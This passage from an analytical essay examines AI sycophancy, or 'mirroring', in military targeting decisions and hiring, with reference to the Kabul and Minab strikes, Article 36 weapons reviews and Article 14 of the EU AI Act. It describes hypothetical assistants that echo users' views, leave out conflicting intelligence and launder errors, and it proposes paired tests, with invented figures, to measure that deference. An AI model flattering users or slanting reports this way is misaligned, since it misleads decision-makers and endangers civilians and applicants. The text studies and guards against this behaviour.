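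The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. It accepts some of the Protocol's rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, and Just Security's analysis treats Article 57 as one of these rules. At the time of the Kabul strike, the Pentagon's law of war manual said that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt. The manual was revised in July 2023 and now tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

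Courts judge commanders on what they could have known at the time. The best-known formula comes from the 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator", making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The judges applied a similar test of reasonable belief to whether a person was a legitimate target. Said's reasoning about Kabul was similar. Overt Defense's *No Disciplinary Measures Recommended Over Mistaken Kabul Drone Strike* (2021) reports his view that misidentifying the car was "not unreasonable", given the intelligence.

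### Honest mistakes and who answers for them

An honest mistake can breach international humanitarian law without being a crime. According to Just Security, the duty to attack only military targets is objective, so hitting a civilian car or school is on its face a breach, whatever the attacker believed. The United States, however, considers it enough that the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target was military. Failing to take feasible steps to verify a target is a separate breach.

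War crimes usually require much more than carelessness. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, covers attacks *intentionally* directed at civilians or civilian objects. Under its Article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required intent, so a sincere mistake can excuse someone even if it was careless. The Galić judges also accepted recklessness as sufficient for guilt, though not mere negligence. Lothar Rendulic, a German general, devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet advance that never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge in 1948 because he had honestly judged the situation as it appeared to him.

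Just Security considers dereliction of duty under American military law a more realistic charge in cases of bad intelligence. A prosecutor would have to prove that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and neglected it, but not that the service member meant to hit a school.

Command responsibility makes a commander criminally liable for crimes by her subordinates that she failed to prevent or punish. The Rome Statute requires that a military commander knew or should have known of the crimes. (Just Security gives a stricter test, conscious disregard of clear information, which the statute reserves for civilian superiors.) Under either test, a subordinate must first have committed a crime, so a commander is not liable on this basis if everyone below her made an honest mistake. McKenzie called himself "fully responsible" for the Kabul strike, but this had no publicly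 known legal consequence.

### The same afternoon with a mirroring assistant

Suppose the strike team had used a language model with access to the intelligence reports and a written log of the video. At three in the afternoon, an analyst types that the men are loading explosives into the Corolla and asks which reports this matches. A mirroring assistant could list the reports about white Corollas and deliveries of supplies, leave out the ones that conflict, and describe the fit as strong. Every line would be true, like the sequences that confirmed people's guesses in the number puzzle. The commander would then hear that the video and the AI both supported the analysts' view.

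An independent assistant might have helped a great deal. If the military had given it only the coordinates of the second compound and asked who used it, the assistant might have found the aid group's office, which McKenzie said the military "now" knew about.

The strike team misled itself without software, so a mirroring AI would not have introduced a new kind of error, but it would have made the existing one harder to notice. People come to recognize a colleague who agrees with everything, whereas Cheng and colleagues' participants often mistook an echoing AI for an objective one. If every analyst used the same assistant, each would also receive the same encouragement separately, and their agreement with each other would look more independent than it was.

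Jonathan Kwik of the Asser Institute thinks better design can never remove sycophancy entirely, so he also recommends user training, along with tools and procedures for cases in which a model is still sycophantic. In June 2026, an article in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, called sycophancy a "severe threat" to operations. According to Liu (2026), in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, the article warned that AI could validate commanders' existing choices by distorting assessments and ignoring alternatives, making miscalculation and collateral damage more likely. Liu mentions no actual incident, so the article shows concern about sycophancy but isn't evidence that it has caused harm.

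The remedies are sensible but incomplete. The Asser Institute's summary of Kwik's work suggests using reinforcement learning to penalise a model for agreeing when the user is wrong. This requires trainers to know the right answer, which is much harder when the question is what is happening in a Kabul courtyard than when it comes from a quiz. The summary also suggests teaching officers to avoid wording that triggers agreement. That would help with leading questions, but a model can also pick up an officer's leanings from past conversations, which she cannot reword.

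Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, proposes safeguards against a different failure, in which AI filters out alternatives before a commander sees them. Some would also help against mirroring. Requiring the system to present competing hypotheses would have displayed "aid worker" as a possibility in Kabul. Separating the person who finds a target from the one who approves the strike would also help, provided the approver's software doesn't receive the finder's conclusion. But Talbert's requirement that a commander give a one-sentence reason before a strike would do little, since a mirroring assistant would supply the sentence.

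### Whether its agreement counts as verification

Verifying something means checking it in a way that could show it to be false. Article 57 does not mention independence, but an assistant that fully mirrors the commander cannot provide such a check, because if she believes the courtyard is clear, it will say so whether or not children are there. By Goldman's measure, its agreement adds no evidence. A commander who has verified the target by other means has still done her duty, but she cannot count the assistant's answer towards it. If the assistant only partly mirrors her, its agreement adds some evidence, though less than she is likely to think.

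The word "everything" strengthens this reading. An analyst can ask a question neutrally, or ask it twice with opposite assumptions, in under a minute. It is hard to call such a quick check infeasible, even when a car bomb may be on its way.

A defence lawyer could reply that nobody expects a pilot to recalibrate her altimeter during a landing, and that equipment faults are the responsibility of those who test it before use. This is fair if someone has tested the assistant for mirroring and told the user the results. Otherwise, the user is relying on an instrument whose error, unlike an altimeter's, depends on the user's own hopes.

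Article 57 therefore comes closer than Directive 3000.09 to requiring an advisor that is independent of the human, but only by implication. It also places the duty on the people who plan and decide on attacks, who may have no say in how the software behaves.

### Must a reasonable commander know that it mirrors?

The Galić test concerns a reasonably well-informed person, and by late 2026 such a person has had ample warning that AI systems can agree with their users too readily. OpenAI withdrew a model for sycophancy in 2025, Kwik published his argument the same year, and the Chinese military's newspaper has covered the subject. An officer who uses these systems for targeting would struggle to argue that nobody could have expected the problem.

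But the test also depends on the person's actual circumstances. A captain whose service issued her the software, certified it and gave her no training has some reason to trust it. Even if she knows that chatbots flatter people, she can't tell from that whether this one did so on this question. Chandra and colleagues' simulations suggested that mirroring is particularly hard to detect when an assistant does it only some of the time.

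Under a reasonable standard, she would probably need to know that the advisor tends to mirror its user and to ask neutral questions when she has time, but she would not need to detect every instance. Responsibility for the rest would shift to those who chose the system and decided what to teach its users.

Kwik's proposal for training therefore has an awkward legal side effect. Officers trained to avoid leading questions will find it harder to excuse asking one, so an armed force that trains nobody leaves its officers with a better defence. The state would still be answerable for failing to take feasible precautions, but perhaps no individual would be.

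The standard itself could also drift. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, worry that as fast, AI-assisted targeting becomes normal, it will change what counts as a feasible precaution or an honest error. If every reasonable commander consults an agreeable assistant, a court may find that a reasonable commander would have made the same mistake.

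### Pleading an honest mistake

Said accepted that the Kabul team had made an honest mistake, even though its members could point only to their reading of the intelligence and their agreement with each other. A mirroring assistant would also have given them a written assessment, from an approved system, that the car matched the threat. This would be a strong defence where a crime requires intent. The accused only needs to have sincerely believed that the target was military, and an advisor that repeats her belief tends to make it more sincere. A similar problem arises when a commander relies on a lawyer who knows which answer she wants.

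The log could count against the officer on a charge that requires only negligence. If it shows that she wrote "confirm these are explosives" and never asked what else the containers might be, a prosecutor could argue that her wording was itself a failure to verify. If she knew from her training that such wording produces agreement and used it anyway, she might come close to recklessness. Mirrored advice therefore makes intent harder to prove and could make carelessness easier to prove, but only if the military keeps the exact wording and someone reviews it. In a case like Kabul, where Said found no individual negligence in the criminal sense, the more likely result is another breakdown for which no one in particular is held responsible.

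Software also leaves a gap in command responsibility. An intelligence officer who knowingly slants a report to please a commander may be committing an offence, and the commander may have to answer for tolerating it. A model that produces the same slanted report commits no offence, so the commander has no subordinate's crime to answer for.

### What is known about AI in the Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. According to EconoTimes, a UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 people killed, including 123 children. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base, but between 2013 and 2016 it was fenced off and turned into a school. Its bright walls and sports field were visible in satellite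 images, but the Defense Intelligence Agency's targeting data still labelled it as military.

Accounts of AI's part in this have changed. In March, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former officials and others who blamed human analysts for missing the changes. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, and the base would have been on a list compiled over many years. Albergotti thought AI might have prevented the strike, since an internet search could have turned up the school. In October, according to EconoTimes's summary, Bloomberg's sources said that the Maven Smart System took in the outdated label and recommended the site as a target, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much.

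The two accounts are partly compatible, because people could have made the original error and software could then have passed it on. The pace of targeting would have made the error harder to catch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. Defense One (2026) concluded that the software let targeting move faster than people could validate the targets. Retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. As of late October, the Pentagon had not published its investigation.

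None of these accounts suggests that Maven, or the Claude model connected to it, changed its answer to suit a user. Bloomberg describes automation bias. If the officers had suspected that the building was a school, Maven would presumably still have recommended it as a target, because the recommendation came from an old record. Maven's advice was wrong even though it was independent of the officers by the definition used for advice to an individual.

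The case is closer to mirroring if we treat the organisation as the decision-maker. The military already believed that the site was a base, and the software returned that belief in a more authoritative form. Just Security suggests that AI may have "laundered" the mistake in this way. An officer who saw the agency's label and Maven's recommendation might have thought she had two sources, when both came from the same one. She needed evidence from outside the database. Such evidence existed in the satellite images and, according to The Decoder, in an analyst's note about changes at the site, which was written years earlier but never reached the targeting system.

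Minab is harder to excuse as an honest mistake than Kabul, since the planners had years to check a fixed building. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions. Woodcock and Dorsey go further and call relying on data known to be outdated arguably reckless. They cite a former agency analyst who alleged that staff had repeatedly warned their superiors about old records. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Just Security, writing before much of this evidence emerged, thought that the facts then known fell well short of showing the required intent.

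Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Whether the AI really verifies anything will depend partly on how staff phrase their questions. Every model that Botas and colleagues tested was more agreeable when the prompt took a claim for granted, as "Confirm that this naval facility is still active" does. A system would be more likely to notice a school if staff gave it only a recent, unlabeled image and asked what the building was.

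## Legal review of a military advisor whose answers depend on who asks

An armed force could test how its software responds to leading questions before any officer relies on the answers. It could do so during the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires. In an Article 36 review, a state that is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

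### Who reviews, when and against which rules

The treaty leaves the procedure to each state. As Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, a standing committee, a single official or even a commander in the field can carry out the review. The reviewers need to know the relevant law and understand the item's test results. Buchan doubts that a commander could always get enough technical help to review a complex AI system.

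The duty to review begins as soon as a state studies the item, and the review usually becomes more thorough once development starts. A state that buys a finished system must also review it and cannot rely on the seller's opinion or another state's review. Buchan would treat an existing item as new if someone changes it materially. Australian Department of Defence rules also take this approach, requiring a legal review of any "new or materially modified" weapon, means or method before it enters service.

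Reviewers assess the item against all the international law that binds the state, including humanitarian, human rights and environmental law. Article 36 doesn't require them to decide whether the item is efficient, ethical or worth the money. They consider its normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. They can also approve an item with conditions, such as allowing an autonomous incendiary weapon to attack buildings and empty vehicles but not people.

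Compliance is poor. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but Buchan cites a count of fewer than 20 that are known to review new weapons. Wolf, Sanders and colleagues (2024) call such reviews "far from universal" in *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, their report on a meeting in Sydney where experts from eight states compared their practices. The United States and Israel never joined the Protocol but still review new weapons. The United States says it does so as a matter of policy and denies that customary law requires it.

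### Is an advisor a "means or method of warfare"?

The Protocol doesn't define "weapon", "means" or "method". If a targeting assistant is a critical component of a missile system, reviewers would probably have to examine it along with the missile, as the Netherlands and Switzerland have said of targeting sensors. The dispute is about software like the chatbot on the headquarters network, which can injure people only if someone acts on its answer. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes the risk from such software as indirect for this reason. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target, by contrast, can kill without further human input.

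Klonowska (2022), a researcher at the Asser Institute, argues that software should be reviewed even if its effects are indirect. She points out that the Protocol's drafters left the terms open partly so that states could not avoid the duty to review by inventing new kinds of tools. In 2003, Justin McClelland, who reviewed weapons for the British armed forces, defined a means of warfare as equipment that isn't itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. Mine-clearing vehicles are one example. Many states now also review cyber capabilities, which may do damage only through a long chain of effects. Klonowska thinks that if all of these need review, so does software that helps people decide whom to attack.

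Her argument could cover every map and radio in an army, so she proposes four criteria to limit it. The item must carry a risk of breaking international law, be integral to critical military decisions, interpret or filter information rather than only display it, and be intended for use in hostilities. A live video feed would fail the third criterion, but software that picks out targets in the video would meet it. Klonowska's book chapter, *Article 36* (2022), words the criteria somewhat differently and calls for a review of any item that meets all four. An assistant that reads intelligence reports and tells an officer whether a building is clear would meet the criteria in both versions.

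Buchan considers Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems that suggest people and buildings as targets, to be means of warfare even though analysts vet the suggestions and officers make the final decisions. He would exclude software that only maps terrain or helps aircraft navigate. A state could object that McClelland's definition requires a *direct* impact, while advice affects an attack only through the person who takes it. Buchan rejects this argument, and his reading seems the better one. If Maven sped up American targeting as much as reports suggest, it is hard to see how that isn't a direct impact on offensive capability, whoever approved each strike.

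In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the Geneva Conventions, treats AI inside a weapon as part of the means of warfare and AI that influences how weapons are used as part of the method. It considers a legal review compulsory for any decision-support system that is part of a weapon or of the process by which a force expects to use one. For other AI involved in decisions to use force or detain people, it recommends a review at least as a matter of policy. A government could therefore review a planning chatbot without conceding that the treaty requires it.

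The United States already reviews weapons on this basis, but its policy covers only "weapons or weapon systems". Australia's rule also covers means and methods in general, so the same assistant might need a legal review in Australia but not in the United States. Buchan names no state that reviews decision-support software as policy, and state practice may still lag behind the ICRC's recommendation.

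### Why an ordinary test would miss the problem

If a state does review the officer's planning assistant, the reviewer would first look for a rule that prohibits it and would not find one, because no treaty bans software for agreeing with its user. Article 36 itself does not require the advice and the user to be independent of each other.

An officer may fall short of her duty to verify targets if she counts an answer that mirrors her own judgment as a check. Buchan argues that reviewers must pay close attention to whether an item makes it harder for commanders to comply with such rules and, if it does, should attach conditions. Reviewers therefore have a legal reason to test for mirroring, which might otherwise look like a question of product quality.

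Buchan's example is an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun. It distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed on stable ground in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. Testers can go to a test range and measure its accuracy under both sets of conditions without knowing anything about the officer who will send it out.

They can't do the same with a mirroring assistant, because its accuracy varies with the user's opinion, much as the vehicle's varies with the weather. If they give it target files and ask neutral questions, it may do very well, because they will be testing it only in conditions where it has no opinion to mirror.

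Officers normally tell their staff what they think, and much staff work takes a conclusion for granted, so leading questions are part of normal use, though the vendor could argue that they are misuse and fall outside the review. *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, a guide from CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre in Estonia, notes that reviewers cannot assess a means of warfare without considering how a force expects to use it. If officers will ask leading questions in practice, the reviewer should test the assistant with them.

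The assistant may also change after the review. If it remembers conversations, it could be giving each officer slightly different advice within a month. A developer may also replace the underlying model at any time. In the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025), two Dutch military scholars ask whether Article 36 reviews can deal adequately with systems whose behavior may change after the review. They point out that this problem is the same whether the AI guides a drone or looks for weaknesses in a network.

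### Designing a paired test

A reviewer could give the assistant the same target files several times and change only the information about the user's opinion. The user could have no leaning, favour the strike, or oppose it. The reviewer should ask a factual question, such as whether the evidence shows that the target is military. A recommendation would be harder to interpret, because goal mirroring alone could change it.

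A change in the factual answers would still not prove undue deference, because the officer's opinion may be good evidence. Botas and colleagues mostly avoided this problem in their Pander Score by choosing general questions on which users were unlikely to know anything the model didn't. They also screened out prompts that introduced new evidence. A military reviewer can't rely on this approach, because an officer may know many things about a building that aren't in the file.

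Reviewers can test for deference with BASIL's method, which compares how a model responds to an opinion from the user and to the same opinion from a third party. Atwell and colleagues left the third party unspecified, so a model might reasonably trust the user more or less than that person. For a military review, testers should give both people the same record. For example, both versions of the file might describe the person who holds the opinion as an analyst who has watched the building for two days and whose past assessments were right 80% of the time. The opinion is then equally good evidence in both versions, so any extra shift towards the user is deference.

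This control is imperfect. Atwell and colleagues expect that mentioning only one outside opinion will suggest to the model that the user shares it. Some deference would then also appear in the third-party version, and the test would understate the problem.

Testers can make this comparison without knowing the right answers. Atwell and colleagues used it on questions that often have no agreed answer, such as whether an action was moral. Target files can present a similar problem, because the truth about a building may never be known. But the test measures deference, not accuracy. Atwell and colleagues found that the effect of sycophancy on a model's reasoning depends on whether the model otherwise reacts too strongly or too weakly to evidence. If it reacts too weakly, deference can accidentally bring it closer to the right answer. A reviewer should therefore include some old cases whose facts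 investigators later established.

Yes-or-no answers are easy to count, but they hide partial deference. Botas and colleagues give the example of an employee who is nearly certain that a deal will fail, but tells his confident boss that it might not work out "but there is still hope". He hasn't endorsed his boss's view, but he has moved towards it. To capture such shifts, the researchers had other language models estimate two probabilities for each claim: the one implied by the user's prompt (v) and the one implied by the answer (c). They then fitted a line for each claim:

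log-odds(c) = α + β × log-odds(v)

The term α allows for some claims being more plausible than others, and β measures how far the answer moves with the user's apparent belief. The Pander Score is the average β multiplied by 100. At a score of 20, an answer that started at 50% rises to about 64% when the user's apparent belief rises from 50% to 95%. A reviewer could use the same method to detect an assistant that never calls a doubtful building clear but sounds more reassuring when the officer wants to strike it.

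### A worked example with invented figures

The figures in this example are invented. A reviewer prepares 200 target files and gives the assistant five versions of each. She counts the assistant as endorsing a file if it reports that the evidence shows a military target.

| Opinion included with the file | Files endorsed (of 200) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 60% |
| Third party favours the strike | 132 | 66% |
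| User favours the strike | 156 | 78% |
| Third party opposes the strike | 110 | 55% |
| User opposes the strike | 92 | 46% |

The user's support raised endorsements by 18 percentage points, while the same opinion from an equally reliable third party raised them by 6. Those 6 points may be a reasonable response to evidence, and the remaining 12 are deference to the user. The reviewer could not separate the two if she compared only the first and third rows.

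To check that this isn't chance, the reviewer compares the two versions file by file.

| | User favours: endorsed | User favours: not endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| **Third party favours: endorsed** | 126 | 6 |
| **Third party favours: not endorsed** | 30 | 38 |

The assistant gave the same answer in both versions for 164 files, so these reveal nothing about the difference between the versions. Of the other 36, it endorsed 30 only when the opinion was the user's and 6 only when it was the third party's. If it made no difference who held the opinion, the reviewer would expect about 18 of each. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, measures the imbalance:

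(30 − 6)² ÷ (30 + 6) = 576 ÷ 36 = 16

A value this high would occur by chance alone less than once in 10,000 tests. The size of the effect is less certain. With 200 files, the 95% confidence interval for the 12-point effect runs from about 6 to 18 points.

The calculation assumes that the files are independent. If 20 of the 30 files came from one operation and relied on the same blurred drone video, the evidence would be much weaker than the statistic suggests. Random variation in the assistant's answers is less of a concern, because it should change about as many files in one direction as in the other.

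The last two rows of the first table also matter, because the assistant's independence depends on how it responds when the user leans the other way. Endorsements rise by 32 points when the user switches from opposing a strike to favouring it, and by 11 when the third party does. The 21-point difference is a better measure of the assistant's lack of independence than the 12 points from one side alone.

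A reviewer could not decide from these figures alone whether the assistant is lawful, because no rule sets an acceptable level of deference. The reviewer would have to examine the 30 files. If they are borderline cases and the assistant expresses doubt in both versions, a warning to users may be enough. If the files include homes and schools that the assistant called military only because the officer did, approving it for target verification would be hard to defend.

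### What a reviewer could require

The most direct remedy is to have the assistant give its advice before it learns the officer's view. It could produce an assessment from the file alone and save it where nobody can edit it. The officer would then add what she knows about the building, and the assistant would answer again using that information. Comparing the two answers would show her how much the advice depended on what she added.

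Having the assistant answer first could worsen automation bias, which the ICRC wants legal reviews to take into account. A reviewer could avoid this by requiring the officer to record her view beforehand where the assistant cannot read it, so that each reaches a conclusion independently.

The officer's view can reach the assistant even if she never states it. If her staff wrote the target file, its title may be "Proposed strike on militant warehouse", and its summary may leave out whatever they found unconvincing. Even a neutral request to assess one building among thousands is evidence that somebody suspects it. Adding some buildings that nobody suspects to the queue would make that evidence weaker. Testers could also run the files with and without such titles and summaries to see whether the assistant's answers change.

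Limits on memory would remove another way for the assistant to tailor its answers to the officer. A reviewer could require the system to keep the shared facts it needs, such as the rules of engagement and the list of protected sites, but delete each user's opinions and past decisions between cases. The assistant doesn't need to remember that an officer approved her last 40 strikes. Testers could check whether a user's history changes a particular model's answers by giving it two invented histories, one from an officer who approves nearly everything and one from an officer who often refuses, and asking the same neutral question after each. The factual answers should be the same.

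A software update may require a new legal review. Buchan thinks that only material changes do. He gives the example of making a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel, which he considers immaterial. Australia's guidance goes further and extends legal review of autonomous weapons throughout their time in service. It may be hard to tell in advance whether a software update is material. The 2025 update to GPT-4o unintentionally made the model more sycophantic, so a reviewer who read only a description of the update's purpose might have missed the change.

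The ICRC recommends repeating tests and updating legal reviews when a modification alters a system's function or effects. Rerunning the test is the only reliable way to know whether an update has changed how the advisor mirrors its users. A sensible condition would be to keep the approved version fixed, rerun the paired test before installing any new one, and hold a full legal review if deference has risen by more than an agreed amount. Contracts would have to bar the vendor from changing the model without notice.

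A reviewer could also send the assistant back for more training. Atwell and colleagues significantly reduced sycophancy by training models to update their probabilities consistently with Bayes' rule. The third-party versions would then show whether the training had also made the assistant ignore reliable observers. The reviewer should want the training to reduce the 12 points without removing the 6.

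### Secrecy, cost and realism

States usually conduct Article 36 reviews in secret. Buchan notes that this secrecy leads to uneven standards and to doubts about whether some states review weapons rigorously or at all. The public would probably never learn that an assistant had endorsed 156 files for one user and 92 for another. However, a state could publish its test method without revealing the target files or the results. France has proposed that states exchange information on their review procedures and agree on best practices. A paired test would be easier to share than most weapons tests because another state could run it on its own files.

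The test requires little computing but considerable human work. Five versions of 200 files require only 1,000 answers, whereas Botas and colleagues collected about 201,000 from 18 models. But specialists have to write realistic files, make sure that the versions differ only in the opinion, and study the cases in which the answers change. Using fewer files would save money but make the results less conclusive. With 50 files, the same 12-point difference might come from 8 changes in one direction and 2 in the other. McNemar's statistic would then be 3.6, just below the usual threshold of 3.84, and the vendor could fairly say that the result might be due to chance.

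A government short of specialists may ask the vendor to do the testing. The ICRC's *Collaboration without over-reliance* (2026) warns that the wish to make military AI "lawful by design" could lead states to trust their suppliers too much. The buying state can use the vendor's results, but it still has to do its own review. It should at least write the test files itself, because a vendor that knew them in advance could train the assistant to pass.

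Test results may not carry over to operations, which is the strongest reason for caution. Botas and colleagues had two language models write their prompts, and on conversational questions every model they tested scored between 8 and 22 points higher with one writer's prompts than with the other's. The ranking of the models changed little. This suggests that a paired test is good for comparing two assistants, or two versions of one, but that a 12-point result in the laboratory can't be assumed to hold at headquarters.

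Prompts from real staff work would make a test for mirroring more realistic, but new systems have no such records and adversaries keep changing their behaviour. Human Rights Watch argues that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and that the battlefield has in practice become a testing ground. Some testing for mirroring has to happen after deployment, because only then does the advisor have real users with real opinions. Auditors can do this testing afterwards from the logs, so it need not put anyone at risk.

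The ICRC also recommends that developers record the limits of their tests and make that record available to users. An officer who reads that nobody has tested her assistant in conversations longer than five turns, or with more than a week of memory, would at least know when she had gone beyond what the reviewer approved.

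## Human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act

An assistant that helps an officer choose targets falls outside the European Union's AI Act, because Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the exceptions in Article 2 apply even to practices the Act bans. If the maker sold the same software to a company for ranking job applicants, some of the Act's strictest rules would apply.

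The Act entered into force in August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Its "high-risk" category includes systems for recruitment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as well as AI in some products, such as medical devices. Article 14 requires human oversight of all high-risk systems.

That requirement does not apply yet. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them less than a week before the deadline. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. Recruitment software counts as stand-alone, according to the National Law Review.

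### What the overseer must be able to do

The amendments do not seem to have changed Article 14, since the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition updated in July 2026, marks no changes to it. The article's first paragraph requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. Under the second, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in the system's intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse.

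The third paragraph of Article 14 divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, usually the company that develops and sells the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

Under the fourth paragraph, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables the overseer to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

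- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system informs or recommends human decisions
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

Article 14(5) applies only to remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by camera. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

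### A recruitment assistant that learns what a manager likes

Suppose a company gives a hiring manager an AI assistant that ranks applicants and learns from her decisions. She favours confident people from two universities she knows well, and after a few months the assistant puts such people at the top of every list.

The provider can satisfy most of Article 14(4) even if the assistant still mirrors its user. The instructions explain that the assistant learns from the user's choices, so she understands roughly how it works. They also warn her about automation bias, but she sees no sign of it in herself because she would have picked the same people anyway. She can overrule any ranking or switch the assistant off, though she rarely wants to. She watches for unexpected results, but the assistant seldom produces any because it has learned her taste.

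The duty to enable correct interpretation is more promising. If the screen shows "92% match", she may think the applicant is very likely to do the job well, when the figure measures similarity to people she has already chosen. A regulator could reasonably require the provider to explain what the figure measures. The assistant's dependence on her opinions is also a limitation that she should be able to understand. Knowing this would keep her from mistaking the ranking for a second opinion, but she still wouldn't have one.

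Article 14 therefore requires the human to be able to judge independently of the system. It mentions the risk of people deferring to a system, but not the risk of the system mirroring their views.

### The only bias in the text

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They call the decision to mention only automation bias "somewhat arbitrary", since overseers are also prone to confirmation bias and to algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust algorithms even when they are more accurate than people.

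The legislative history doesn't explain the choice. The reference was already in the Commission's draft of April 2021. A European Parliament opinion had warned, citing experiments, that people might trust AI more than their own judgment, but the final recitals (the explanatory notes at the start of the Act) leave this out. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have chosen to tolerate human error as long as it doesn't shift decision-making power to machines.

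If so, the manager's assistant is hardly a concern, because the manager has kept all her power. But Article 14 also explicitly aims to protect fundamental rights. If she rejects an applicant because of his ethnic background, he suffers discrimination whether the prejudice began with her or with the software.

Some remedies for automation bias could make mirroring worse. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that providers have an incentive to make overseers reject too many outputs instead of too few, for instance by displaying doubts about the system's reliability. A manager who distrusts her assistant will fall back on her own opinion, the same one the assistant's ranking was based on.

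Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that deployers should share the provider's duty under Article 14. The provider must enable awareness of automation bias, but they find that the deployer controls workload, training and other causes of it. This mismatch is at least as much of a problem for mirroring, because the provider designs the assistant to learn, but the manager supplies what it learns after the sale.

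Proving a breach would be difficult. One decision rarely shows that a bias influenced it, and rerunning the process as an experiment would be expensive, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses. An expert who checks the timestamps for hurried approvals might catch a manager who rubber-stamps every list, but not one who spends 20 minutes on each applicant and always reaches the answer the assistant learned from her.

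It may also be unclear what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a provider promises that the selection rate for any minority group will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system picks four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. This breaks the provider's own rule, but the human overseer may still decide that the process was fair. If the assistant mirrors the overseer, the overseer could be judging an imbalance that their own preferences produced.

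### Twelve assumptions about human oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, lists twelve flawed assumptions about oversight in its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It presents the list as an account of how oversight works in practice, not as a legal interpretation.

| What people wrongly assume about | The assumptions |
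|---|---|
| The technology | It will operate only in the conditions its designers expected. It will hand over unusual cases to a human. |
| How people and systems interact | Automation doesn't influence human judgment. A decision isn't automated if a human supervises it. Operators have real authority to decide. People and machines work better together. Operators have adequate means to override the system. Explanations improve oversight. Oversight can make up for a poor system. |
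| How people behave | Operators know what to do. They are able to do it. They have "fitting intentions". |

Most of these concern a person who can't or won't resist the machine, but the last is closest to mirroring. An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce risks and considers everyone the decision affects. Without such intentions, the EDPS warns, the human and the system may converge on unfair outcomes, such as excessive loan costs or wages set to favor profit over workers.

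A mirroring assistant can produce the same convergence when the manager wants to hire fairly but doesn't notice that she mistakes confidence for ability. The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research: a means of intervening, access to relevant information, the freedom to overrule the system, and fitting intentions. The manager could formally meet all four, unless the relevant information must include evidence that doesn't depend on her own preferences.

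The EDPS also describes an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received advice from an AI designed to reduce bias, some from an AI not designed to do so, and some received no advice. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. This gives reason to doubt that human reviewers will filter out an AI's bias just because they are free to reject its advice, although the experiment did not test mirroring.

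### Risk management and the choice of purpose

Other parts of the Act might address mirroring, even though Article 14 doesn't. Article 9 requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, and test the system before selling it. It covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Mirroring seems to be such a risk, since the provider decides whether the assistant learns from the manager.

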